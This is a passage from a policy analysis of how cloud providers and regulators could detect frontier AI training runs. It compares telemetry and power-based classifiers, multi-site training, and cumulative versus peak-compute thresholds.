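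Perlmutter's largest jobs differ from language-model training in ways a provider could observe. In jobs with more than 512 GPUs, the median job kept its chips busy only about 20% of the time, perhaps because the chips spent so long waiting for data from one another. No job lasted more than 48 hours, but that is the supercomputer's limit, and a user can save the state of a long calculation and continue it in another job. Cankur and colleagues also recorded which arithmetic circuits each job used. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so heavy 64-bit activity would support a customer's claim that it is running a simulation.

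These traces cover one AI laboratory, one medical project, one internet company's internal cluster and the scientists who use one supercomputer, but none samples the customers of a commercial cloud. They give a reasonable idea of how large and small jobs differ, but not of how many customers renting 10,000 or 20,000 chips are training a model.

### Capacity that stays above the threshold all year

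For a customer that leases an entire large cluster, the threshold stops being informative after the first day. Suppose a developer leases 100,000 GB300s for a year. At 40% utilisation, these chips can do 10^26 operations in 13 days, so the developer could complete up to 28 runs of that size, one after another. It could also spend the whole year serving users. Its allocated peak is 2.25 × 10^20 operations per second in either case.

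The SAKURAONE project shows the same problem at a much smaller scale. Its allocation stayed at 800 GPUs while its use of them changed. From mid-January to early March 2025, the project regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 servers to continue pre-training its models. From mid-February, it gradually moved to jobs on three to 16 servers, probably for fine-tuning, which is shorter training on a specific task. The operators could see this change in the cluster's scheduler log, but a provider without the log would have seen only the constant allocation.

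When a customer leases a fixed allocation, the provider needs another way to tell when a large job starts and ends. It could ask the customer to give notice of each large run and compare the notices with the size of the groups of accelerators that exchange data. The customer usually uses nearly all of the building's electricity, so a power meter on the supply line would mostly measure that customer's work.

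### How a classifier recognises training

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. To build one, researchers run many jobs of known types and record measurements from the chips, such as power draw once a second. They label each recording as training, inference or something else, and cut it into short windows. They summarise each window in a few numbers, such as the average power, how much the power varies and whether it repeats a pattern. A learning program searches these summaries for combinations that go with each label. For a new window, the classifier gives a probability that the chip was training, and the user chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. The researchers test the classifier on runs they kept out of the learning stage.

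*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier for detecting training that uses nine readings NVIDIA chips already provide: power, temperature, two clock speeds, the amount of memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, and how much data passes in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. The readings don't reveal the customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job.

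The researchers recorded 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, including scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They used nine models of GPU. Their classifier combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a time window. With 30-second windows, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The paper presents these figures as a baseline without concealment, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and the researchers had deliberately disguised the training in 421 of the runs.

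The classifier is accurate partly because training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as only reading it. The model has to compute gradients as well as predictions, which takes about three times as much arithmetic. Patel and colleagues' 2023 study of Microsoft's cloud, which Rahman and Tajdari cite, also found that inference uses less power than training in real data centers. But a provider doesn't know how much text a customer is processing, and inference on three times as much text could use the same energy as training. The classifier therefore also uses how the readings change over time.

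These experiments were far smaller than a frontier run. No machine in the study had more than eight GPUs, and the average recording lasted under three minutes. The study's categories of training also don't include reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement learning run, a classifier might correctly label most of the chips as doing inference and still mislead the provider about the job. Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on a type of ordinary job that they had left out of its training data. The average accuracy was 97.6%, which suggests that the classifier can identify some types of job that were not in that data.

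Another limitation is that the classifier detects whether a GPU is training, but not how many GPUs are training the same model. If it flags all 20,000 of a customer's chips, the customer may be training one large model or fine-tuning 2,500 small ones on eight chips each. To tell these apart, the provider still needs to know how many chips are training each model.

### Detecting training from electrical power

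On bare-metal machines, a provider can't rely on readings that pass through the customer's software, but it can measure the electricity going into the rack or the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether that is enough to identify a training run.

One method detects the rhythm of synchronous training in a building's power use. The chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients. Because they do this together, the building's power use rises and falls with each training step. Inference has no such common rhythm, since requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing. The training rhythm isn't perfectly regular, because a slow or overheated chip can lengthen every step for minutes or hours, so the method uses a sonar technique that follows a tone as its pitch drifts.

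This detector scores how well a series of power readings fits a slowly drifting rhythm and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Unlike Rahman and Tajdari's, it doesn't learn from labelled examples. The researchers tested it on simulated power records for a data center in which one large job accounted for 90% of the AI load and several small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. The large job was training in half of the comparison and inference in the other half. They ran the detector on five minutes of readings at a time. With the alarm set so that 1% of the inference cases triggered it by mistake, the detector caught at least 96% of the training cases. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough for this method.

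The researchers deliberately gave inference large power fluctuations in the simulation to make it harder to tell apart from training. In other respects the simulation was easier than reality. A large cloud building may have many customers behind one meter, and a training run that draws a tenth of the metered power would be harder to detect than one that draws nine-tenths. Meters on individual racks would help with this problem.

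The assumed rhythm is also fast for a frontier run. The simulated training jobs complete a step every 0.7 to two seconds on average, but steps take around 20 seconds on Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, and the published figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply about six seconds. A long step can contain faster rhythms as small portions of the batch pass through the chips, and the detector might be able to pick these up. Otherwise, it would have to search for slower rhythms over longer periods, since five minutes contain only 15 steps of 20 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measurements from a real facility with many GPUs, and that the detector also flags other work with a similar cycle.

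Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rates in both studies, in some cases substantially.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of examined cases that are training, is low enough. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 five-minute windows from large customers, and 20 of them contain training. At the power study's rates, the detector would catch 96% of the 20, or about 19. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 980, or about 10. Roughly one in three of the 29 alarms would be false.

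The telemetry classifier catches slightly more training but has three times the false-alarm rate. On the same 1,000 windows, it would produce about 20 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Rahman and Tajdari report that over 97% of their classifier's alarms were correct, but more than half of the windows in their data came from training runs.

| Training windows per 1,000 | Power detector: correct and false alarms | Telemetry classifier: correct and false alarms |
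|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 and 10 | 20 and 30 |
| 200 | 192 and 8 | 198 and 24 |
| 500 | 480 and 5 | 495 and 15 |

These numbers are a good reason to apply a capacity threshold first. Training is probably more common among customers with 20,000 connected chips than among all customers. If so, a provider that runs a classifier only on the larger customers will get a higher share of correct alarms and have fewer customers to question. Nobody can yet say which row of the table applies to a real cloud, because the published traces lack the necessary customer data.

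The provider can also wait for more evidence, for example by acting only when two windows in a row raise an alarm. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a customer that never trains anything would trigger about three alarms a day. If errors in neighbouring windows are independent, requiring two alarms in a row still catches about 18 of the 20 training cases in the example and reduces the expected number of false alarms from ten to 0.1.

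Errors in neighbouring windows often have the same cause. A scientific simulation that alternates between computing and exchanging data once a second may trigger the power detector all day, and repeating the test will not correct the error. To show that the simulation isn't a training run, the provider would need different evidence, such as heavy use of 64-bit arithmetic or a scheduler log that the customer agrees to share.

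## How to count a run spread over several sites

The largest developers now train some of their models on chips in several buildings or cities at once. A provider that counts each site separately sees only part of such a run, but adding up all of a customer's sites may combine unrelated jobs. The best unit to count depends on how the sites exchange data. Some developers join large data centers with dedicated fibre and train in step, as they would inside one building. Others use low-communication training, which works over much slower links.

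### Large data centers that train in step

Electricity is the main reason for using several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) adds that compliance rules sometimes keep valuable training data in one location. Smaller customers may use several sites because, as *CrossPipe* (2025) points out, a cloud often can't provide a large block of GPUs in one region.

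Google has spread training runs over several sites since its first Gemini models. According to *Multicluster training*, a collection of notes on published runs, Google grouped 4,096 TPUs into a "superpod", placed one replica of the model in each, and synchronised the superpods within and across data centers. It later split Gemini 2.5's training across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Kryś and colleagues found no public figures for the distances between the sites used for GPT-4.5 or for Gemini 1.5.

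Microsoft has disclosed more about its network than about any run on it. In 2025 it said its dedicated AI network had a bandwidth of up to 400 terabits per second. At that rate, two sites could exchange the 2 terabytes of gradients in the earlier example in 0.04 seconds. With a tenth of the bandwidth, the exchange would take 0.4 seconds, which is still short compared with a step of 10 or 20 seconds. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the fibre is new and some is cable that the company had bought years earlier and repurposed.

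The best public measurement of how much splitting a run slows it comes from NVIDIA, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number divided equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The divided run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run, and utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%.

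NVIDIA kept the loss small by limiting the data sent between sites. The GPUs at each site added up their own gradients, exchanged the sums with the other site, and then distributed the result locally. The gradient data therefore crossed the long link only once per step in each direction, however many replicas a site held. NVIDIA also split the exchange into pieces and sent them while the GPUs were still computing.

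*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation from the fibre maker Corning, reports less favourable results than NVIDIA's. In the simulation, delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce GPU utilisation. The two sets of results needn't conflict, because the loss depends on how much computation is available to hide the delay. Both companies sell products for this market. NVIDIA's figures cover one model on about 3,000 chips, and nobody has published a comparable test with 100,000.

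Epoch AI estimated how far the approach could scale, using a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about five seconds. With bandwidth of 6,000 terabits per second between neighbouring sites, 15 times Microsoft's figure, the sites could synchronise in 0.22 seconds. Even if computing stopped during each synchronisation, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

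Counting each building separately would record half of NVIDIA's test, but less than a tenth of the run in Epoch's plan even at the largest site. The smallest site in that plan has 300 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GPUs. At 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second each, those GPUs have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10^20, well above the 10^20 threshold in the revoked executive order. A regulator who counted by building would therefore still learn of all 23 sites, but would badly underestimate the size of the run.

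### Training with rare synchronisation

Low-communication training reduces the traffic between replicas instead of building a faster network for it. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), from 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, explains how it works. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data without contacting the others, and ends up with its own weights, θ_1 to θ_M. The replicas then compute the average change,

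Δ = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M,

and treat it like a single large gradient. A second optimisation rule uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. All the replicas then start again from the new weights.

If H is 500, the replicas communicate 500 times less often than in standard training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that performance fell only slightly at that setting in the original DiLoCo experiments. Developers can reduce the traffic further by compressing each update.

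The replicas drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them then gives a worse model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with eight workers on slow internet links. Synchronising every 500 steps instead of every 100 raised the share of time the workers spent computing from 36% to 74%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 22.7. With 1,000 steps, perplexity reached 28.2. Synchronising 500 times less often can therefore make the model considerably worse in some set-ups.

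Adding replicas also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI interprets an earlier study as showing that going from one replica to eight was equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 replicas gives a factor of six. Google's newer results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports an average benchmark score of 64.1% with eight replicas, against 64.4% for standard training. That 0.3-point gap may still correspond to a noticeable difference in compute, so the two findings are compatible. The paper compares the two methods only up to 9 billion parameters, far below the frontier, although it finds that Decoupled DiLoCo does relatively better as models grow.

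In Google's latest version, the replicas no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and each replica sends a small part of its weights at every step to spread out the traffic. In a simulation with eight data centers, this method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while standard training needed 198. Google also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

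*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed multi-site run with a detailed technical report. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They synchronised every 30 steps and compressed each update more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic by a factor of over 4,000. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

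Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on some other tests, and LLaMA-2 had trained on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and training recipes differed too, so the scores don't isolate the effect of rare synchronisation. According to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

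Two companies claim larger models. 0G lists one with 107 billion parameters and says its method communicates 357 times more efficiently than standard synchronisation, though it describes the method as a general training framework rather than one particular run. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports an early run with a 100-billion-parameter model at roughly 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. These are the companies' own figures, and Cruz doesn't present Orion as a finished model.

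Parameter counts make these projects look closer to the frontier than they are. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations (six times its parameters times its tokens), roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch put the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, 1/300 that of a frontier data center. The batch size and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply a speed of about 8 × 10^16, which would make the frontier data center nearly 4,000 times faster.

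### Four ways to count

Suppose a developer rents 12,000 chips from one provider at each of two sites linked by dedicated fibre, and trains one model on all 24,000. The same provider supplies another 10,000 chips in other regions for serving users. A second provider supplies 6,000 for small experiments. The table shows the developer's peak under four ways of counting.

| Count by | Peak in chips | Runs it captures in full | Unrelated work it may add |
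|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 12,000 | runs inside one building | the customer's other jobs in that building |
| Network | 24,000 | runs across sites with fast dedicated links | the customer's other jobs on that network |
| Customer, across one provider's sites | 34,000 | any run on that provider's chips, including low-communication runs | serving and small jobs in every region |
| Customer, across providers | 40,000 | runs that combine several providers' chips | nearly all of the customer's computing |

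Counting by building is the easiest method for outsiders to check, because a building has a known location and power supply. But it treats two halls on the same campus as separate even if a developer uses both to train one model, as Google did with nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5. It would also count only half of the hypothetical developer's run.

**Network.** Counting by network gives the right answer in the example, but one network can carry very different work. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, describes the company's linked sites as "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". But TechInformed reports that the same network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's Superintelligence Team and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Counting every chip on the network would combine the work of all three. Counting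 by customer within the network would separate OpenAI from Microsoft, but it could still combine the Superintelligence Team's training with Copilot's answers to users.

The boundaries can also change even when no chips move, as with Oracle's network groups. NVIDIA sells Ethernet equipment that can carry traffic within or between data centers, and operators can shift capacity from one use to the other.

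Low-communication training makes it harder to choose the minimum bandwidth that defines a domain. If the provider sets the minimum at the terabits per second that synchronous training needs, Google's four-region run looks like four separate jobs. If it lowers the minimum to a few gigabits per second, almost any two data centers qualify, since Douillard describes that much bandwidth as relatively achievable over existing connections. The network count then includes everything the customer holds with that provider. The November 2026 rule already comes close to this, because it adds up linked facilities with no minimum bandwidth.

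A provider can use its own billing records to count a customer's chips across all of the provider's sites. This count would capture a low-communication run that stayed on the provider's chips, but it also produces more false alarms. The total for the invented developer is 42% too high, and a company that serves many users could easily have several times more chips for serving than in its largest training run. Chips in several regions are weak evidence of anything, because customers often have to take them wherever they are available.

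One option is to add up all the accelerators a customer uses at the same time across providers. Kryś and colleagues think it will be hard to detect a run that uses several clouds at once unless the providers share information. But a customer's total mostly measures the company's size, and a large company will exceed almost any threshold whether or not it is training a model.

Even the widest count fails when a run has no single customer. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips without a central coordinator. Covenant-72B is closer to the decentralised kind. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run, and none of the four counts would combine them. An investigator would have to identify the run first and then look for its participants. This was fairly easy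 for Covenant-72B because a public blockchain recorded who took part, and because a project that recruits strangers has to advertise.

For ordinary customers, the provider's best option is to record both the network peak and the provider-wide peak, which it can calculate from the same records. The network peak is still the better figure to compare with a threshold. If the provider-wide peak is much higher, the provider can check whether several sites appear to be training at the same time and exchanging data regularly. Each full synchronisation of the model in the earlier example would still involve sending about 2 terabytes per replica before compression. Backups and data transfers can be just as large, so the traffic is useful evidence mainly when there are also signs of training at both ends.

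These peaks may also change during a run. Google tested a run with four permanent groups of chips and up to 12 more when spare capacity became available. With 12 extra groups, training took 38% less time. The peak for an hour could be four times the peak for a month, which is another reason to calculate it for several window lengths. Google's method can also mix chips of different generations without making the faster ones wait, so adding up their peak rates overstates the run less than in synchronous training.

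### Do large sites still give frontier runs away?

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication methods make training less visible and make splitting a run among providers more feasible. They don't claim to know how likely developers are to try this. They expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, because synchronising less often changes how a developer can use compute but doesn't reduce how much it needs. They also think export controls on chips will remain relevant. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that rules based on large sites are not enough on their own, and recommends registering more clusters and tracking chips.

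Epoch AI is more confident that frontier training will stay visible. It thinks compute is easy to track in a few massive data centers, or in many smaller but still large ones joined by dedicated fibre. It expects developers to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to spread training across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. Even then, it expects the sites to be hundreds of megawatts or more.

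Training over the internet would have to grow enormously to change this. Epoch found that the compute used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts they can gather enough chips to keep up that pace, and doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

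Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a threshold should catch. Epoch's argument is strong if the aim is to watch whoever is at the frontier, because that developer needs so many chips that each of its sites is likely to stand out. The argument is weaker if the aim is to catch every run above a fixed size, since some of those runs may be well behind the frontier. Epoch estimates that a network with the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar in scale to GPT-4's training run. It concedes that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers, and expects those projects to be not that far behind the frontier.

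## Whether concurrency or cumulative use picks out dangerous runs better

A developer can stay below a peak threshold by training more slowly, without splitting the run across sites. A run of 10^25 operations takes 2,000 H100s about 146 days at 40% utilisation, or 24,000 of them about 12 days. Both runs would produce roughly the same model if they used the same methods and data.

A developer needs a minimum amount of computation and a minimum rate of computation to finish a training run of a given size by a given date, so a low value of either can rule a customer out. A customer that has used only 10^24 operations with a provider hasn't trained a 10^25-operation model there, and a customer with 2,000 H100s can't train one in two months. A low total rules out the run whatever the deadline, but a customer with a low rate could still finish it by training for longer. Neither measure can show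 that a customer trained a model, because the same chips could have done other work.

### Five customers and two measures

Suppose a provider questions customers who use more than 10^25 operations in total, or whose largest cluster has a peak capacity above 10^19 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the second threshold takes 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, so a customer who trains for longer can reach that total while staying below the second threshold. The provider has five customers with H100s and can't see what they are doing, so it assumes 40% utilisation for all of them. Both training runs in the table use slightly more than 10^25 operations.

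| Customer | Chips and time | Total operations | Peak in largest network, per second | Total above 10^25? | Peak above 10^19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast training run | 24,000 for 12 days, one network | 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^19 | yes | yes |
| Slow training run | 2,000 for 146 days, one network | 10^25 | 2 × 10^18 | yes | no |
| Serving fleet | 24,000 for a year, eight networks of 3,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^18 | yes | no |
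| Short test | 24,000 for six hours, one network | 2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^19 | no | yes |
| Scattered servers | 24,000 for a year, eight per server, ordinary connections | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^15 | yes | no |

A threshold on cumulative use excludes the short test, and a threshold on peak concurrency excludes small fleets that run for a long time. The scattered servers have a tiny peak only because the provider counts the chips on each network separately. If it ignored the bandwidth between chips and counted them all together, the servers' 24,000 chips would give the same peak as the fast run.

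If the provider questions only customers who cross both thresholds, it finds only the fast run and misses the slow one. Questioning everyone who crosses either threshold would mean questioning all five customers. Lowering the rate threshold to 10^18, roughly the peak needed for 10^25 operations in 8.6 months at 43% utilisation, would catch the slow run, but the serving fleet would then cross both thresholds too. The fleet would also cross both original thresholds if the company served its users from one large cluster instead of eight smaller ones.

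A total also needs a starting date. A customer that keeps 300 H100s busy reaches 10^25 operations after 2.7 years, so a provider that never resets the count will eventually flag almost every long-term customer. The provider could count only the last 90 days, but it would then be measuring an average rate, since reaching 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation. The slow run would escape this count as well, because it uses only about 6 × 10^24 operations in any 90 days. In practice, a provider chooses between an average over months and the highest level that a customer held for a few hours or days.

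### Timing, cost and audit

A reservation shows a customer's capacity before training starts, but total operations accumulate only as the customer uses the chips. Egan and Heim conceded that this makes it hard to identify in advance who will cross a threshold in total operations. They expected providers to notice anyway, because customers had to request and negotiate such large orders ahead of time. In effect, they relied on capacity as an early sign that a customer would cross the threshold.

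For cases where the order reveals too little, they suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, the 80% warning comes 29 days before the end of the slow run but less than two and a half days before the end of the fast one, which leaves little time to question a customer, let alone involve a regulator. If the customer books 24,000 chips for a fixed 12 days, the provider can calculate total use that day. The rate is therefore most useful for rentals with no fixed end date and for short rentals that customers keep extending.

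Egan and Heim also expected most customers to stay far below the threshold and a few to exceed it from the start. If so, exactly where the provider sets either threshold hardly matters. Runs like Beam's pre-training, at a third of 10^25 operations, fall between these two groups, and nobody has published how common they are among cloud customers.

Both measures rely mainly on billing records, so neither costs much or requires access to code or data. The cumulative total is less exact because, unlike peak capacity, it depends on an assumed utilisation. For a run like Beam's, that assumption could make the total wrong by a factor of nearly three.

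A log of capacity over time reveals more about a customer's plans than a yearly total, because it shows when the customer started its large projects. A provider could limit this disclosure by keeping the log private and reporting only the peak.

An auditor can check capacity in one visit by counting the installed chips, but the count won't show who used them earlier. Cumulative use is easier to check afterwards, because invoices cover the whole period and a provider that understated a customer's chip-hours would also have to explain the missing revenue.

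Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold on cumulative computation is hard to evade if the regulator sets it slightly above what the largest existing models used in training. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few providers have large enough clusters. The argument works well for a run ten times over the threshold, but a run that exceeds it by half could be split between only two providers, or between two accounts that one provider has failed to connect.

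### Why laws count totals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that around 20 models appeared to have crossed that line by the end of 2024. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act also identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them. None of these definitions depends on how many chips a developer used at once.

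Legislators have a good reason to prefer cumulative compute to peak concurrency. Scaling laws describe an observed relationship between a model's performance and the number of operations used to train it, regardless of how quickly the developer carries them out. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that a developer can't easily reduce training compute without also making the model less capable. But a developer can halve the rate of computation by taking twice as long. The delay is a commercial disadvantage, but the slower run can produce a model that is just as dangerous.

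Totals also suit a law that places duties on a model's developer. The developer can estimate the total before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and the total still applies to the model after the chips are used for other work. Because the total rises with the cost of training, a threshold based on it mostly exempts small companies and academic researchers.

A provider can't observe this legal total, though. The law counts the operations that went into one model, while the provider knows how many a customer may have used across all its work. Egan and Heim note that a development project, including experiments and false starts, may take two to four times the computation of the final run. A customer with 2 × 10^25 operations on its account may therefore have trained a model with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The provider's figure is an upper limit, so it is useful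 for checking a developer's claim that a model falls below the legal threshold.

Later training makes the legal total even harder to check. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires a developer to add the computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. Those jobs may happen months later, perhaps with a different provider. Heim recommends counting only pre-training, because customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and a developer would otherwise have to report again after every small change.

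As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They estimate that fine-tuning begins to raise a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, when it uses 14.4% of the original compute. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model already over the bill's threshold.

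### A rule with three thresholds

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) combines total compute and the rate of compute use with a third measure, the bandwidth between servers, to catch developers who split up a run to stay below a legal limit. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that these providers identify their customers and share reports on large jobs, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

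The provider first classifies each job separately. If the customer declares a job to be training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise it compares the job's total operations with a threshold C, its rate with a threshold R, and the bandwidth between its servers with a threshold B. It classifies the job as "training" if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a C of 10^24, so that the provider also notices a piece one hundredth the size of a run at the limit. R and B need no such margin, because dividing a run into successive pieces doesn't lower its rate or bandwidth.

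In the second step, the provider looks at all of a customer's flagged jobs together. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another, and of jobs that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. It inspects the customer if a sum reaches the legal limit, or if the sum divided by the time reaches R. Seferis and Fist want R to be low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three to four years. They regard such a run as "effectively safe" because they argue that the field will have moved on by then.

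They give no number for R, but 10^26 operations over three years is about 10^18 per second, which some 2,700 H100s would deliver at 40% utilisation. The EU's limit of 10^25 works out to about 270 H100s. The next table applies the rule to the five customers, treating each of the serving fleet's networks and each scattered server as a separate job.

| Customer | Label for a limit of 10^26 | Inspected, limit of 10^26? | Inspected, limit of 10^25? |
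|---|---|---|---|
| Fast training run | training | yes | yes |
| Slow training run | potentially training | no | yes |
| Serving fleet | training | yes | yes |
| Short test | potentially training | yes | yes |
| Scattered servers | non-training | no | no |

The first step flags every case except the scattered servers. Reaching any one threshold triggers a flag, and some thresholds are easy to reach. For example, a job that keeps about 80 H100s busy for a year uses 10^24 operations. Seferis and Fist set B at the bandwidth of the best available connections, which two modern AI servers can reach as soon as they are switched on. Almost every customer with a modern cluster would therefore be "potentially training". The serving fleet even gets the stronger label, because companies now serve large models over the same kind of network they use for training.

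The total adds almost nothing in the second step. A customer that reaches 10^26 operations in less than three years must have averaged more than R, which is 10^26 operations per three years, so the provider has already flagged that customer for its rate. The total makes a difference only for runs longer than three years, which Seferis and Fist consider safe.

With R at this level, their rule amounts to inspecting anyone who holds more than about 2,700 H100s, for any purpose and any length of time. About 1,200 GB300s, or 17 racks, have the same capacity. With the EU's limit, two racks would be enough to trigger an inspection. A minimum duration of one day would at least exclude short tests.

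Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they think a needless inspection does less harm than a missed run, and because few companies can afford frontier training. But a company can rent 17 racks without being anywhere near the frontier, which weakens the second reason.

Seferis and Fist also point out that a developer can't hide training by adding fake activity, because extra work never lowers the total, the rate or the bandwidth that the training needs. But they average the rate over the whole job, so a customer can lower it by keeping the job open after training. If a customer trains on 24,000 chips for 12 days and then keeps the job open on a single server for 200 more days, the average rate falls about 17-fold, while the sustained peak stays the same.

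Seferis and Fist reason from their assumptions and don't test the rule on customer records. No published study appears to have compared cumulative use and peak concurrency on real cloud customers. Such a study would need customers whose work is known, including some that trained large models. Researchers could then count how many of those training runs each measure finds when the same number of customers are questioned. Cloud companies have released job logs, but Seferis and Fist consider them unrepresentative of frontier training.

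### Whether either measure tracks danger

Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a rough guide to the harm it might cause. A customer's peak concurrent capacity is a less direct proxy, since it indicates how much training compute the customer could use in a given time. Any doubt about the link between compute and danger therefore applies to both peak capacity and cumulative use.

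Researchers disagree about how well compute indicates risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds one camp that supports well-designed compute thresholds, another that rejects them as a poor guide to risk, and a third that would use them only together with measures closer to the risk itself. Sara Hooker belongs to the second camp. Ansari's review of hardware mechanisms quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

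Heim replies that a threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Many laws first sort things by a crude measure, such as a car's weight or a building's height, and then apply more careful tests to whatever exceeds the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, so the white paper proposes using such tests to adjust the compute threshold over time instead of replacing it. This defence also applies to a peak threshold, as long as crossing it leads only to questions.

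**Better algorithms.** Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much less from the formula

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

in which k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures how good the training methods are. The researchers first estimate k from families of models trained with the same recipe, then follow how b changes over time. If b rises by d in a year and the logarithm is natural, developers can reach the same capability with e^(d/k) times less compute.

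Published estimates of the yearly saving in compute range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). At 3-fold, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. At 60-fold, it would take less than 2 × 10^23 after one year, and a developer could repeat the slow run in the same 146 days on about 33 H100s. For a fixed deadline, the minimum rate falls in proportion to the total, so switching measures doesn't help. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer GPU became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

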